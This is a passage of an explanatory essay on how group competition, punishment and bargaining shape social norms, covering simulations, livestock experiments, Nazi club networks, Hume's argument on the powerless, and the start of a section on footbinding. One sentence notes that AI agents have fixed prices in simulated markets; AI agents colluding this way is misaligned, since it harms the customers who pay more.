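Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson put punishment and group competition together in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003). Their simulation has three types of people. Defectors never contribute to the group, cooperators contribute but do not punish, and punishers do both. At the start, one group consists entirely of punishers and the other 127 entirely of defectors. *Model 11*, a tutorial that rebuilds the simulation in code, sets out what happens in each round:

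1. Cooperators and punishers contribute, which lowers their own payoff by 0.2. They fail to do so by mistake 2 per cent of the time.
2. Punishers fine every member of their group who did not contribute. In a group of *n*, each fine takes 0.8/*n* from the target and 0.2/*n* from the punisher.
3. Each person looks at one other person, and is more likely to copy that person's type the higher the other's payoff is. In 99 cases out of 100 the other person belongs to the same group.
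4. The groups pair off at random, and each pair fights with a probability of 0.015. A group's chance of winning is ½ + (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)/2, where *d*<sub>1</sub> is its own share of defectors and *d*<sub>2</sub> is its rival's. A copy of the winning group replaces the loser.
5. One person in a hundred changes type at random.

Without punishment, competition between groups kept cooperation common only in very small groups, but with punishment it did so in much larger ones. Cooperation increased with more frequent conflict and decreased with more mixing between groups.

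Punishment makes so much difference because punishers lose little once nearly everyone complies, as in Henrich and Boyd's model. In a large group where everyone means to contribute and 2 per cent slip, a punisher loses about 0.004 per round by punishing, a fiftieth of what each contributor gives up. An occasional war is enough to offset the advantage of cooperators who leave the punishing to others. Once punishers make up more than about a quarter of a large group, defectors lose more from being punished than they save by not contributing.

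In this model, a contribution adds nothing to any member's payoff, and its only benefit is a better chance of winning a war. In the tutorial's version, everyone begins each round with a payoff of 1. Members of a fully cooperative group end up with slightly less than 0.8, while members of a group of defectors keep the full 1. The cooperative groups take over the population even though their members have lower payoffs. This simplification isolates the effect of conflict and leaves out whatever people gain when their group escapes conquest, but it shows that a norm can spread this way without making daily life better for anyone.

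### Strength and welfare

A norm can have one effect on a group's strength, meaning its power to survive, win and attract imitators, and a different effect on its members' welfare.

| Effect on strength | Effect on members' welfare | Invented example | What competition between groups tends to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Neighbours feed an injured worker until she can work again | Spread it |
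| Bad | Bad | The electric shocks in Alexander's country | Remove it, if some rival group lacks it |
| None | None | People greet each other with the left hand | Leave it to chance |
| Good | Bad | Every man serves twenty years in the army on poor rations | Spread it |

Competition cannot remove a bad norm that every group in a region shares, because the between-group term for that norm is zero when the groups do not differ. Competition also spreads many norms at once. In the simulation, the winner replaces everything about the loser. Real conquerors often pass on much of their way of life, and imitators often adopt much of it, because nobody can be sure which parts made the winner strong. A pointless or mildly harmful custom can therefore spread along with a useful one.

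The army norm is the difficult case for anyone who hopes that competition will favour humane values. Suppose that norm A gives a group a strength of 100 and its members a welfare of 10, while norm B gives a strength of 120 and a welfare of 6. Each norm starts with half the population, and its share grows each round in proportion to its strength. After *t* rounds, the ratio of B's share to A's is 1.2<sup>*t*</sup>.

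| Round | Share living under B | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 71% | 7.1 |
| 10 | 86% | 6.6 |
| 20 | 97% | 6.1 |

The shares don't depend on the welfare figures. B would spread just as fast if its members had a welfare of 1 or 15. If it were 15, B's spread would make life better.

How often strength and welfare go together therefore matters. Hungry soldiers desert and fight badly, so a harsh norm may add less strength than its designers expect. If mistreatment reduced B's strength to 95, B's share would fall to about 37 per cent after ten rounds. Dafoe conjectures that, for a while in the industrial era, states may have needed healthy and educated citizens to be strong. The arithmetic doesn't show how often strength and welfare go together or how long that will last.

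How norms spread also matters. Welfare helps a norm spread when people copy or join a neighbouring group because its members seem to live well, but not when they copy whoever won the latest war. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares some learned traits to viruses, which spread regardless of their hosts' well-being.

The Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan, provide a historical case. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries the Nuer expanded rapidly at their neighbours' expense, and many Dinka families survived and joined Nuer tribes. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, draw on the anthropologist Raymond Kelly, who traced the expansion to Nuer bridewealth customs, the rules about what a groom's family gives the bride's. These customs helped the Nuer maintain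 larger tribes than the Dinka, and so send more fighters into disputes. This explanation does not require the Nuer to have treated each other, or anyone else, better than the Dinka did.

Smith distinguishes two versions of the theory, which differ on whether a norm that spreads because it helps groups win wars will outlast those wars. In the first, punishment within the group keeps the norm stable, so people continue to follow it after the competition ends. In the second, groups keep burdensome institutions only because rivals threaten them, and these institutions would probably become simpler in a long peace. Only under the second version could the conscripts in the table hope for much from peace alone.

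### How fast groups replace each other

Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tried to measure the speed of the process in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), using anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea. According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, 18 per cent of Mae Enga clans died out in each 25-year generation, and the rate across all the peoples studied ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. The 2003 simulation gives a similar figure. If each round stands for a year, an average group has about a 17 per cent chance of losing a war in 25 years.

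A clan that dies out in this sense stops existing as a group, but most of its members survive. They scatter and join other clans, usually ones where they have relatives. Genes from the defeated group therefore end up among the victors and their neighbours, which is one more reason to doubt group selection on genes. The defeated group's norms can still vanish if the refugees adopt their hosts' customs.

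A rough estimate of the pace assumes that only clans without a certain norm die out, that 16.7 per cent of them do so in each generation, and that the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.167), or 1.2, per generation. At that rate, the norm would take about 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of clans. It would take about 290 years at the highest extinction rate in the records and about 6,800 at the lowest. Real spread would be slower, since clans also lose wars for reasons unrelated to the norm.

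Soltis and colleagues reached a similar figure of at least 500 to 1,000 years for a single trait. They concluded that group selection could help explain the growth of complex societies over many thousands of years, but that it does not justify assuming a custom is good for a group just because the group has it. A norm that harms both the group and its members could easily last for centuries before competition removed it.

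The New Guinea records show how often clans failed, but Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that the cases contain little information about which cultural traits the wars might have favoured. The records therefore support the claim that groups replace each other fast enough for selection to matter in the long run, but they don't show whether the winners had better norms in any sense.

War can cause great suffering while doing very little to select between norms. Turchin's example is New Guinea, where by one estimate 35 per cent of Mae Enga men died of causes related to war, yet more than a thousand languages survive. Far fewer would remain if whole peoples had often destroyed or absorbed each other. Most of the fighting took place between clans that spoke the same language and presumably shared many norms. Turchin attributes the small scale of these wars to mountains and dense forest, and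 contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where a few peoples spread their languages over thousands of kilometres.

### Beetles and hens

Biologists can run group selection in experiments to see how the winning groups succeeded. Michael Wade began doing this with flour beetles in the 1970s. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, a review of livestock breeding research, Wade put beetles into groups at random and selected whole groups for larger or smaller populations. Group selection worked in both directions, but selecting individual beetles did not work.

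*Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) reports that when Wade selected among groups of flour beetles every 37 days, clear differences in population size appeared within three or four generations. His tests found changes in fertility, development time, body weight and cannibalism, each of which explained part of the differences. Flour beetles eat the eggs and young of their own species, so a population can stay small because its members lay fewer eggs or because they eat more of them. Selection on population size does not distinguish between these causes, so a small population does not by itself show that its members restrain their breeding for the common good.

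William Muir's work with hens had a gentler outcome. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that breeding from the hens that lay the most can leave a farmer with fewer eggs overall, because the most productive hens in a coop turn out to be the nastiest, pecking and cannibalising the others. Muir had seen something similar as a student. He told ProSocial World (2016) that when he selected beetles for surviving in groups on very little food, they survived at the expense of other beetles.

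Muir therefore housed hens with the same father together in cages of nine, and selected or rejected each family based on the whole group's performance. Mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Indiana University's *IU biologist’s landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) attributes the fall to less aggressive pecking and adds that egg production more than doubled.

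ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* gives a more dramatic version, in which Muir also bred from the best layer in each cage and ended up with a "nation of psychopaths". The livestock review instead compares the group-selected hens with an unselected line in single-bird cages. The fall in deaths is therefore better supported than the contrast between the two breeding methods that made the story famous.

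Muir's result belongs in the first row of the table of norms, which covers things that are good for both the group and its members. Because dead hens lay no eggs, selecting cages for survival and egg production also selected for birds that left each other alone. But this selection did not protect the hens' other interests. Muir bred birds that could live nine to a cage, and the procedure would have favoured any trait that kept crowded hens alive and laying, whether or not they were comfortable.

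Many later experiments have found group-level effects. The Indiana University article describes a review by Wade and others that screened nearly 3,000 papers and found 280 with direct evidence of selection at more than one level, in organisms from viruses to humans. The reviewers acknowledge that studies with negative results probably went unpublished. The review makes it hard to argue that group selection never works, but a count of positive studies does not show how strong group selection is outside the laboratory or whether the successful groups were pleasant to live in.

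### The dispute over group selection

Part of the long controversy over group selection is about how to calculate the effects of selection. A biologist can divide them into effects between and within groups, or add up how a behaviour affects the reproduction of the individual and its relatives. Smith treats these as two perspectives on the same process, although mathematicians and biologists still argue about whether they always give equivalent results. The choice of method doesn't change how a norm affects the people who live under it.

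A more important objection here is that punishment and cooperation can evolve because they benefit individuals, as Krasnow, Delton and colleagues argued in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015). They simulated groups of 5 to 25 agents that did not compete with other groups. Each agent inherited a tendency to cooperate and a tendency to punish free riders, which could evolve separately. Punishing someone reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by only 0.9, so the punisher lost out unless the target behaved differently later. Targets often did, because agents remembered who had punished them and cooperated whenever that individual was in their group.

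Infrequent punishment was enough to sustain a high level of cooperation. In one run with groups of five, agents came to punish free riders only about 20 per cent of the time, but a free rider still had a 59 per cent chance of being punished by at least one of the other four. Agents in that run cooperated about 90 per cent of the time even when nobody present had punished them before. When Krasnow and colleagues removed the agents' memory, both punishment and cooperation almost disappeared.

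If people mainly punish for this reason, a useless rule like the daily electric shocks would have trouble getting started. Krasnow and colleagues, like Henrich and Boyd, also doubt that real people behave like moralists. This supports the optimistic reply only in part, because the simulation could not have produced a harmful norm. Its agents could punish only free riders, and every contribution benefited all members equally. Outside the simulation, a strong person can also use punishment to make others work for his benefit alone, as a slave owner does.

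In the essay *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that groups do not copy themselves as genes do, and that calling a culture's success "group selection" adds little to what people already call history. He did not expect evolution to make individuals willing to sacrifice themselves for their group. He thought it more likely to make them good at persuading others to do so, and at promoting norms of sacrifice that they intend only others to follow. If he is right, a norm of devotion to the group may exist because of the people who benefit from it, and its popularity is no evidence that it benefits the rest of the group.

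Critics of the cultural version question how faithfully norms pass from person to person. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports the philosopher Kim Sterelny's point that people learn from many others and from their own experience, so a norm seldom has a clear line of descent. Smith finds little evidence that people blindly copy the majority when deciding whether to cooperate. What people say can also differ from what they do. Mukogodo parents in Kenya, for example, say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. If norms influence behaviour this weakly, competition between groups has less to select, and chance and individual choice matter more.

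Smith's own suggestion is more hopeful than the pure theory of group selection. He argues that people judge the norms around them and, where they can, reshape them in their own interest rather than simply absorbing them. People often do well when their group does well, especially in a conflict, so many of the norms they design will benefit the group too. Members' welfare therefore influences norms directly, without the 600 years that selection through war might take. But this works only for people with enough power to reshape the norms, and in most societies many people have lacked that power.

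These critics can all accept that some societies have displaced others. Smith calls the evidence for this irrefutable, citing the spread of farming, the colonisation of the Americas and the rise of nation states. In his account, the winners were larger and better organised, with better technology. He does not list kindness among their advantages, and the colonisation of the Americas would be poor evidence that kindness helps one society displace another.

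### Competition between states

Governments can see a threat coming and copy whatever seems to make a rival strong, so their norms can change without conquest. Two researchers disagreed about what this does to citizens at a July 2025 workshop on societies after artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* recounts that the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented joint work with Dafoe on the history of welfare erosion. MacInnes drew parallels with past episodes and argued that technological competition can sometimes push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. This is the contest between norms A and B, with governments doing the copying.

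Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, replied with an argument from evolutionary game theory that equilibria can preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, for example when only two states compete. The two claims are compatible, since MacInnes said that competition sometimes erodes protections and Patell said that it need not always do so. As with the folk theorem, we cannot infer from the existence of a good equilibrium how likely states are to reach it.

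The prisoner's dilemma shows one reason the number of states could matter, though it may not explain Patell's result. Suppose a state cooperates by keeping a costly protection for its citizens and defects by dropping it to gain an advantage. Two states that expect to go on competing can keep the protection, because each knows that if it drops the protection, the other will too. Among ten states this threat works as badly as it did in Sripada's group of ten, and carrying it out would harm the citizens of every state. The threat also fails between two states if one round's advantage is enough for one to conquer the other. The conquered state could not retaliate, so each has a reason to drop the protection first.

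## Who bears the cost of cooperation

When a state drops a protection for its citizens to keep up with a rival, its citizens bear the burden of keeping it strong. Cooperating groups can also shift the burden to rivals, to people too weak to retaliate, or to subordinates inside the group. Firms that fix prices make their customers pay more, as AI agents have done in simulated markets. Everyone in such a group may be doing their part, so even full cooperation doesn't determine who belongs to the group or on what terms.

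### Rivals

The members of Darwin's victorious tribe helped each other and defeated their neighbours. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, asked whether these two habits could have evolved together. They use "altruism" for helping fellow group members in ways that leave the helper worse off, and "parochialism" for hostility towards outsiders. Each trait seems to put people at a disadvantage. Altruists do worse than the free riders around them. Parochial people miss out on trade with outsiders and help from them in bad years, and some die in the fighting.

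In the simulation, each person inherits a version of both traits, so there are four types: tolerant or parochial altruists, and tolerant or parochial non-altruists. According to the two economists' outline of the program, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, everyone starts as a tolerant non-altruist, in 20 groups of 26. Each generation then goes through these steps:

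1. The groups meet in pairs. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant people in one group multiplied by the share in the other. All other meetings are hostile.
2. In a peaceful meeting, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant person in the other group. Parochial people gain nothing.
3. Only parochial altruists will fight, because non-altruists won't risk their lives for the group. If the two groups' shares of fighters differ by *d*, a hostile meeting turns into a war with probability *d*. The group with more fighters wins with probability (1 + *d*)/2, and otherwise the war is a draw.
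4. War kills 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides. If one side loses, a fraction 2.5*d* of its survivors die as well, whether they fought or not. The winners' children fill the empty places in both groups.
5. Inside each group, every altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all the members share equally.
6. People have children in proportion to their payoffs. A quarter of the new generation moves to another group at random, and one child in 200 gets random traits.

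Suppose that 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another are parochial altruists, and that everyone else is a tolerant non-altruist. When the groups meet, the encounter is hostile 76 per cent of the time, and a fifth of hostile encounters lead to war. The stronger group wins 60 per cent of these wars, and half of the losing group's survivors then die. If everyone in one group were parochial, every encounter would be hostile, however tolerant the other group was.

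The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most people are tolerant non-altruists, only 4 per cent are parochial altruists, and 24 per cent of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. War there kills 3.6 per cent of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate in one estimate for early humans based on archaeological and ethnographic records. The result therefore doesn't depend on an implausible amount of killing. The population sometimes switches between the two states, and the shift from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

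A parochial altruist would expect to have more children by becoming tolerant or by ceasing to contribute, even allowing for the greater risk of defeat. Parochial altruists persist because evenly matched groups avoid war, so the groups they defeat usually contain fewer people like them, and the winners' children take the losers' places. Neither parochialism nor altruism can spread alone, because altruism is rewarded through war, and war requires both parochial people and altruists willing to fight.

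The table shows what each person would get under the simulation's payoffs if everybody in every group were of the same type, leaving out deaths in war. Choi and Bowles do not make this comparison.

| Everyone is a | From own group | From the other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant altruist | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| Tolerant non-altruist | 0 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Parochial altruist | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
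| Parochial non-altruist | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People would be best off in a world of tolerant altruists, but the population doesn't settle there. A tolerant altruist gets back less than a tenth of each contribution and so does worse than a tolerant neighbour who gives nothing, and a peaceful world has no wars to offset this disadvantage. The warlike state has more cooperation within groups than the peaceful one, yet its members are worse off even without counting deaths.

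This does not mean that generosity always comes with hostility. In their simulation, Choi and Bowles deliberately left out some other ways altruism can spread, such as reputation, punishment of free riders, and the growth of altruistic groups without conquest. The simulation therefore shows what happens when only war rewards generosity. Choi and Bowles also stress that nobody has found genes for these traits, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's hostility.

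Some experiments have nevertheless found the combination of behaviours we would expect from the model. In one that Choi and Bowles cite, people in Papua New Guinea gave more to members of their own language group. They could also pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous to a member of their group, and they punished more if that person was an outsider. So people can be willing to enforce a norm of generosity and still be biased about who deserves its protection.

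### Chess clubs and the Nazi Party

Ties that people form for reasons unrelated to outsiders can also help a movement that harms outsiders. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1835 that a lively civic life helped American democracy thrive, and the political scientist Robert Putnam later argued that the decline of civic life threatened it. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) tested whether dense local associations protected democracy in interwar Germany.

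"Bowling for Fascism" uses city directories from the 1920s, which listed local clubs alongside banks and doctors, to count 22,127 associations in 229 German towns and cities. Finding surviving directories meant contacting hundreds of towns. The count leaves out political and religious associations, and almost half of those included were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or animal breeders' societies. The paper then matches the towns to a sample of Nazi Party membership cards, which included 9,169 people from these towns who had joined between 1925 and January 1933.

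The party grew faster where there were more clubs per person. In towns with above-median club density, about 35 people per 1,000 joined over the period, compared with 28 in the other towns, a difference of 27 per cent. Larger towns, Catholic towns and towns with many industrial workers tended to have fewer clubs per person, and Catholics and workers were also less drawn to the party, so the researchers adjusted for all three. After this adjustment, an increase of one standard deviation in club density went with an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in the rate of joining. The link also held for chess, hiking, music and similar clubs on their own, so military clubs did not explain the result.

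The clubs seem to have mattered because they put people in touch with party members they already trusted. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to recruit many new members. Across the sample, existing party members attracted more new ones in towns with more clubs, especially before 1929, when most Germans were unlikely to meet a Nazi by chance.

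Towns with many clubs might also have differed in some other way that made them receptive to the Nazis. To address this, Satyanath and colleagues used records of gymnasts and singers from the 1860s to predict how many clubs a town would have in the 1920s. Towns that had more clubs for this historical reason also had more people joining the party. The test assumes that the early clubs had no other influence on Nazi recruitment sixty years later, which nobody can prove. The tradition of association that helped the Nazis had earlier helped to spread the idea of universal rights. Many of the early clubs were liberal, and among the towns with surviving records, those whose associations took part in the Democratic Congresses of 1848, which proclaimed universal human rights, tended to have more clubs in the 1920s.

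Satyanath and colleagues found that the link between club density and joining the Nazi Party varied with political stability. They ranked the German states by how long governments and ruling parties had lasted and how long moderate democratic parties had been in power. In the less stable half of the states outside Prussia, an increase of one standard deviation in club density went with an increase of 0.44 of a standard deviation in joining. There was no such link in the more stable half, and in Prussia it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Prussia's democratic coalition governed from 1919 to 1932, regularly banned Nazi and Communist rallies, and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking there. The researchers conclude that working institutions can keep the harmful side of civic life in check.

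This comparison covers only 58 towns in the unstable states and 48 in the stable ones, and other differences between the states may have contributed to the result. A stable state government also could not protect its citizens from what happened in the rest of the country. The national government removed Prussia's government in a coup in July 1932, and Hitler took power nationally six months later.

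### People who cannot retaliate

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume asked what we would owe to beings who, unlike rivals, could not fight back. By justice he mainly meant the rules of property and promising, and he thought people keep these rules because they are useful to society. He observed that when food runs short, the authorities open private granaries without the owners' consent, because respecting property would no longer serve its purpose.

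Section III of the book imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so much weaker, in body and mind, that they can never resist us or make us suffer for provoking them. Hume thought that humanity would oblige us to "give gentle usage to these creatures", but that justice would place no restraint on us. They would own things only as long as we let them, and our kindness would be their only protection. His argument goes roughly as follows:

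1. People accept limits on what they take because they benefit when others accept the same limits.
2. They benefit because the others could otherwise rob them, injure them or refuse to deal with them.
3. The creatures can do none of these things, and we can take by force whatever they might offer.
4. We would therefore gain nothing from a rule that restrained us in dealing with them.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives the same result. Suppose a stronger party gets *R* per round by dealing fairly, *T* by taking what it wants, and *P* once the other side has started to retaliate. Fair dealing is stable only if the chance of another round is at least

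(*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the earlier payoffs of *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the chance must be at least 0.5. If weaker retaliation leaves the strong party with 2.5, the chance must be at least 0.8. If the strong party gets 3 or more despite retaliation, it has no self-interested reason to deal fairly, however long the relationship lasts. Hume's creatures cannot retaliate, so *P* equals *T*.

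Hume thought humans stood in this position towards animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, and so to abandon justice and even humanity. His wording suggests the Europeans were mistaken. He also wrote that men in many countries had reduced women to a similar slavery, though he thought women's charm and skill often won them a share of men's rights. So a group can deny people justice because it can coerce them, or thinks it can, even when those people are capable of cooperating.

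The philosopher Charles Mills described an arrangement of this sort in *The Racial Contract* (1997). O'Connor (2022) explains in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* that Mills's contract is an agreement among white people that excludes everyone else, not a bargain with those they oppress. Colonial powers often professed liberal values while denying their subjects the corresponding rights. The powerful did cooperate with each other, and this may have made the oppression more effective.

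The philosopher David Gauthier accepted much of Hume's reasoning in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As a contractarian, he took moral rules to be those that rational people would agree to for their own benefit. He wanted to show that even people who care nothing for each other have reason to be moral. In the prisoner's dilemma, people disposed to cooperate with others like themselves get 3 each, if they can recognise each other well enough. People who would cheat get only 1, because nobody cooperates with them. It can therefore be rational to become someone who keeps fair agreements. But this argument gives nobody a reason to restrain themselves towards those who have nothing to offer. Gauthier acknowledged that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual advantage.

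Gauthier required bargaining to start from a position that nobody had improved by making others worse off. In one of his examples, masters consider freeing their slaves in return for continued service, which would save the masters the expense of coercion and spare the slaves the whip. He argued that the former slaves would have no reason to keep such a bargain once the coercion had ended. This argument helps people whose willing cooperation is worth having, but not Hume's creatures, because their masters hardly need to spend anything on coercion.

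Allen Buchanan, another philosopher, replied in 1990 that a person's basic rights depend on what that person is like, not on what others can gain from them. He also pointed out that the ability to contribute depends partly on how a society organises cooperation. Someone who cannot read may be as useful as anyone else in a farming village but unable to hold most jobs in an economy that relies on written instructions. People who choose the second economy help to decide who can contribute. It would be odd if principles of justice did not apply to that choice but excluded the people it left unable to contribute.

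A contractarian could answer that most people who cannot contribute have relatives who can, and that these relatives will insist on protection for them. This probably protects many people, but it leaves out anyone no contributor loves. It also relies on the relatives' concern for someone else, and Gauthier's theory was meant to work without such concern.

Whoever is right about morality, norms that survive only because they benefit the people who can uphold or upset them will protect the powerless only by accident or because some of the powerful care. Sripada's example of neighbours who shame violent parents shows how such care can become effective. But punishment could equally stabilise a rule that required people to mistreat Hume's creatures, and mutual advantage gives the strong no reason to prefer a protective rule.

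### Unequal terms inside the group

Subordinates differ from Hume's creatures because the group needs what they contribute. That gives them some bargaining power, but not necessarily enough for a fair share. Suppose two players have 10 units to divide, and each demands 3, 5 or 7 without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they demanded; otherwise, both get nothing.

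| | Column demands 3 | Column demands 5 | Column demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row demands 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Row demands 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Row demands 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Row demands 7 and Column demands 3. If Column asks for more, the demands exceed 10 and Column gets nothing, and if Row asks for less, Row gets less. Neither can gain by changing only their own demand, so the unequal split is an equilibrium. It also uses all 10 units, as the even split does.

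Among people who all look alike, this unequal split is hard to organise, because nobody can tell who should demand 7. Some people may demand 7 and others 3, but they will often meet someone making the same demand. This mixture is stable when four-sevenths of the population demand 7 and the rest demand 3. A person who demands 3 always gets it, and a person who demands 7 gets it three times in seven, so both average 3. If everyone demands 5, everyone gets 5. The fair norm has an advantage because the unequal alternative wastes so much. In experiments with this kind of game, people choose the even split almost every time.

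Visible types remove this advantage. If green people demand 7 from yellow people, and yellow people demand 3 from green people, nothing is wasted when a green and a yellow person meet. People only need colour to know which demand to make, so it doesn't have to indicate any difference in skill, need or strength.

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) showed in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* how such a norm can arise without anybody planning it. They simulated 50 dark and 50 light agents, who played this game in random pairs. Agents of both colours followed the same rules. Each agent remembered the demands and colours of its last 20 opponents. It usually made the demand that would have done best against the remembered opponents who shared its current opponent's colour, but 20 per cent of the time it chose at random.

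A run of bad luck can start the process. Suppose a light agent remembers that more than two-fifths of its dark opponents demanded 7, and that hardly any demanded 3. Demanding 5 would succeed less than three-fifths of the time and so earn less than 3 on average. The agent therefore starts demanding 3 from dark opponents. Dark agents who meet enough light agents like this one learn that they earn more by demanding 7. Other light agents then face these demands and learn to settle for 3. Soon every agent has good reason for its expectations, although the pattern began by chance.

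Runs from different random starting points ended in different societies. In one, agents of both colours shared equally with everyone after 150 periods. In another, after 225 periods, agents shared equally with their own colour, but dark agents took 7 in most meetings with light ones. After 260 periods, a third run reached a result that Axtell and colleagues considered particularly disturbing. Dark agents dominated light ones and shared equally among themselves, while light agents fought among themselves over demands of 7 and 3.

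Axtell and colleagues proved that equal sharing is the most stable outcome in the very long run, provided that agents have long memories, the population is much larger than the number of encounters each agent remembers, and random choices are rare. But reaching equal sharing can take an extremely long time. Even without colours, a group of ten agents who remembered 18 opponents needed about a million periods on average to move from a mixture of 3s and 7s to equal sharing. The researchers did not measure how long the class system lasts, because escapes from it were too rare to study even in a small population with short memories.

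The philosopher Cailin O'Connor examined many models of this kind in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). In an interview about the book (UCI School of Social Sciences, *The Origins of Unfairness*, 2021), O'Connor says that people in models without social categories typically end up splitting resources evenly. With categories such as gender or race, one group typically ends up with more. The models need only assume that people recognise the categories, treat members of different categories differently, and learn to do what benefits them. How often unfair norms emerge depends on the details of the model. In the simulations by Axtell and colleagues, two groups reached the fair split more often than either unfair one, but they still kept reaching unfair ones.

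### When categories help a group cooperate

The case is harder when a category helps people to coordinate. Suppose two people must each choose one of two jobs. If they choose different jobs, the person with the pleasant job gets 7 and the other gets 3. If they choose the same job, they get nothing. People who look alike and cannot talk will often choose the same job. When their choices reach a stable mixture, 70 per cent try for the pleasant job and everyone averages just 2.1.

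If one visible type always takes the pleasant job when the types meet, every mixed pair succeeds. One person gets 7 and the other gets 3, so even the disadvantaged person does better than before. O'Connor uses a model like this to explain how gender could have spread as a way of dividing labour. In populations without such categories, people who adopt a visible marker and use it to coordinate can do better than those who do not. Selection for successful cooperation could therefore favour the categories that make lasting inequality possible.

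Two people can get this gain without the inequality by taking turns or tossing a coin. They still avoid choosing the same job, and each averages 5. But they have to agree on the procedure and remember whose turn it is, whereas with a visible category, strangers know immediately what to do. Groups may be more likely to find the fairer solution when their members can communicate easily.

### Power, numbers and enforcers

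So far the groups have had equal power. O'Connor and the philosopher Justin Bruner gave one group more power by letting its members keep something when bargaining fails. Suppose a powerful person gets 2.5 if bargaining fails and a weaker person gets nothing. A powerful person who accepts 3 rather than failing to agree gains only 0.5, while a weaker person gains 3. Powerful people therefore learn to make low demands more slowly, and their group more often ends up with the larger share. If each success also improves a group's position in later bargaining, one group always ends up with a lasting advantage, usually the one that started with more power.

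Small groups can be at a disadvantage even without any difference in power. Members of a minority meet members of the majority more often than the reverse, so they learn sooner how to deal with the other group. If they first learn to make safe, low demands, the majority then learns to exploit this. The minority can instead gain an advantage when high demands work better early on, but an experiment that O'Connor cites found that smaller groups tended to do worse.

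A majority can also end up following a norm it dislikes. Helbing, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, simulated a population in which 80 per cent preferred one behaviour and 20 per cent another, and everyone gained by matching the behaviour of the people they met. When 90 per cent of the minority but only 25 per cent of the majority started with the behaviour they preferred, the minority's preference became the norm for everyone. Although this norm suited only a fifth of the population, average payoffs still rose above their starting level, because people gained more from matching than they lost by giving up what they preferred.

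The people who enforce cooperation can become a burden on the group. *Cooperation, punishment, emergence of government and the tragedy of authorities* (Vilela Mendes and Aguirre, 2009) models a growing group of workers, some of whom also punish shirkers. As the group grows, the workers find it harder to watch everyone, shirking spreads and the group collapses. Adding specialised authorities, who punish shirkers but produce nothing, prevents the collapse as long as they make up no more than a fifth of the population.

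Vilela Mendes and Aguirre had set that limit themselves. When they removed it, the authorities kept multiplying. Once the authorities had made the shirkers learn to work, they had almost nothing to do but still received their share of what the others produced. Eventually there were too few workers to support them, and the group collapsed again. Much the same happened when the number of authorities stayed limited but each could take a growing share.

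These models show that unfair terms can arise without malice or a plan, but not that historical inequalities arose this way. O'Connor notes that the basic versions leave out coercion, and that even those that include power omit much of the violence Mills describes. The models are most useful against the assumption that terms people accept voluntarily must be fair. Each yellow person who demands 3 is making the best available choice, given what green people demand.

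Competition between groups would not reliably correct such terms either. Two societies might each have equal numbers of green and yellow people, who bargain only with the other colour. In the first, every pair splits 10 units evenly, while in the second, one colour always gets 7 and the other 3. Both produce an average of 5 per person, so if a group's strength depends only on its total output, competition favours neither. The unequal society could be stronger if its upper class spends its surplus on weapons, or weaker if its lower class fights badly, revolts or leaves. Even if competition did favour the equal society, the units it splits could be loot from raids on other groups.

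## How harmful norms persist and how they end

Competition between groups can leave in place both unfair terms and customs that hurt nearly everyone who follows them. For about a thousand years, Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet. They usually began when a girl was six to eight, bending her four smaller toes under the sole and keeping the foot wrapped day and night until it took a bowed, pointed shape about four inches long. Binding caused years of pain, crippled survivors and, by one estimate, killed perhaps one girl in ten. The political scientist Mackie (1996) asked in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* why this custom lasted so long and then mostly disappeared within a generation.

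### Why no family could stop alone

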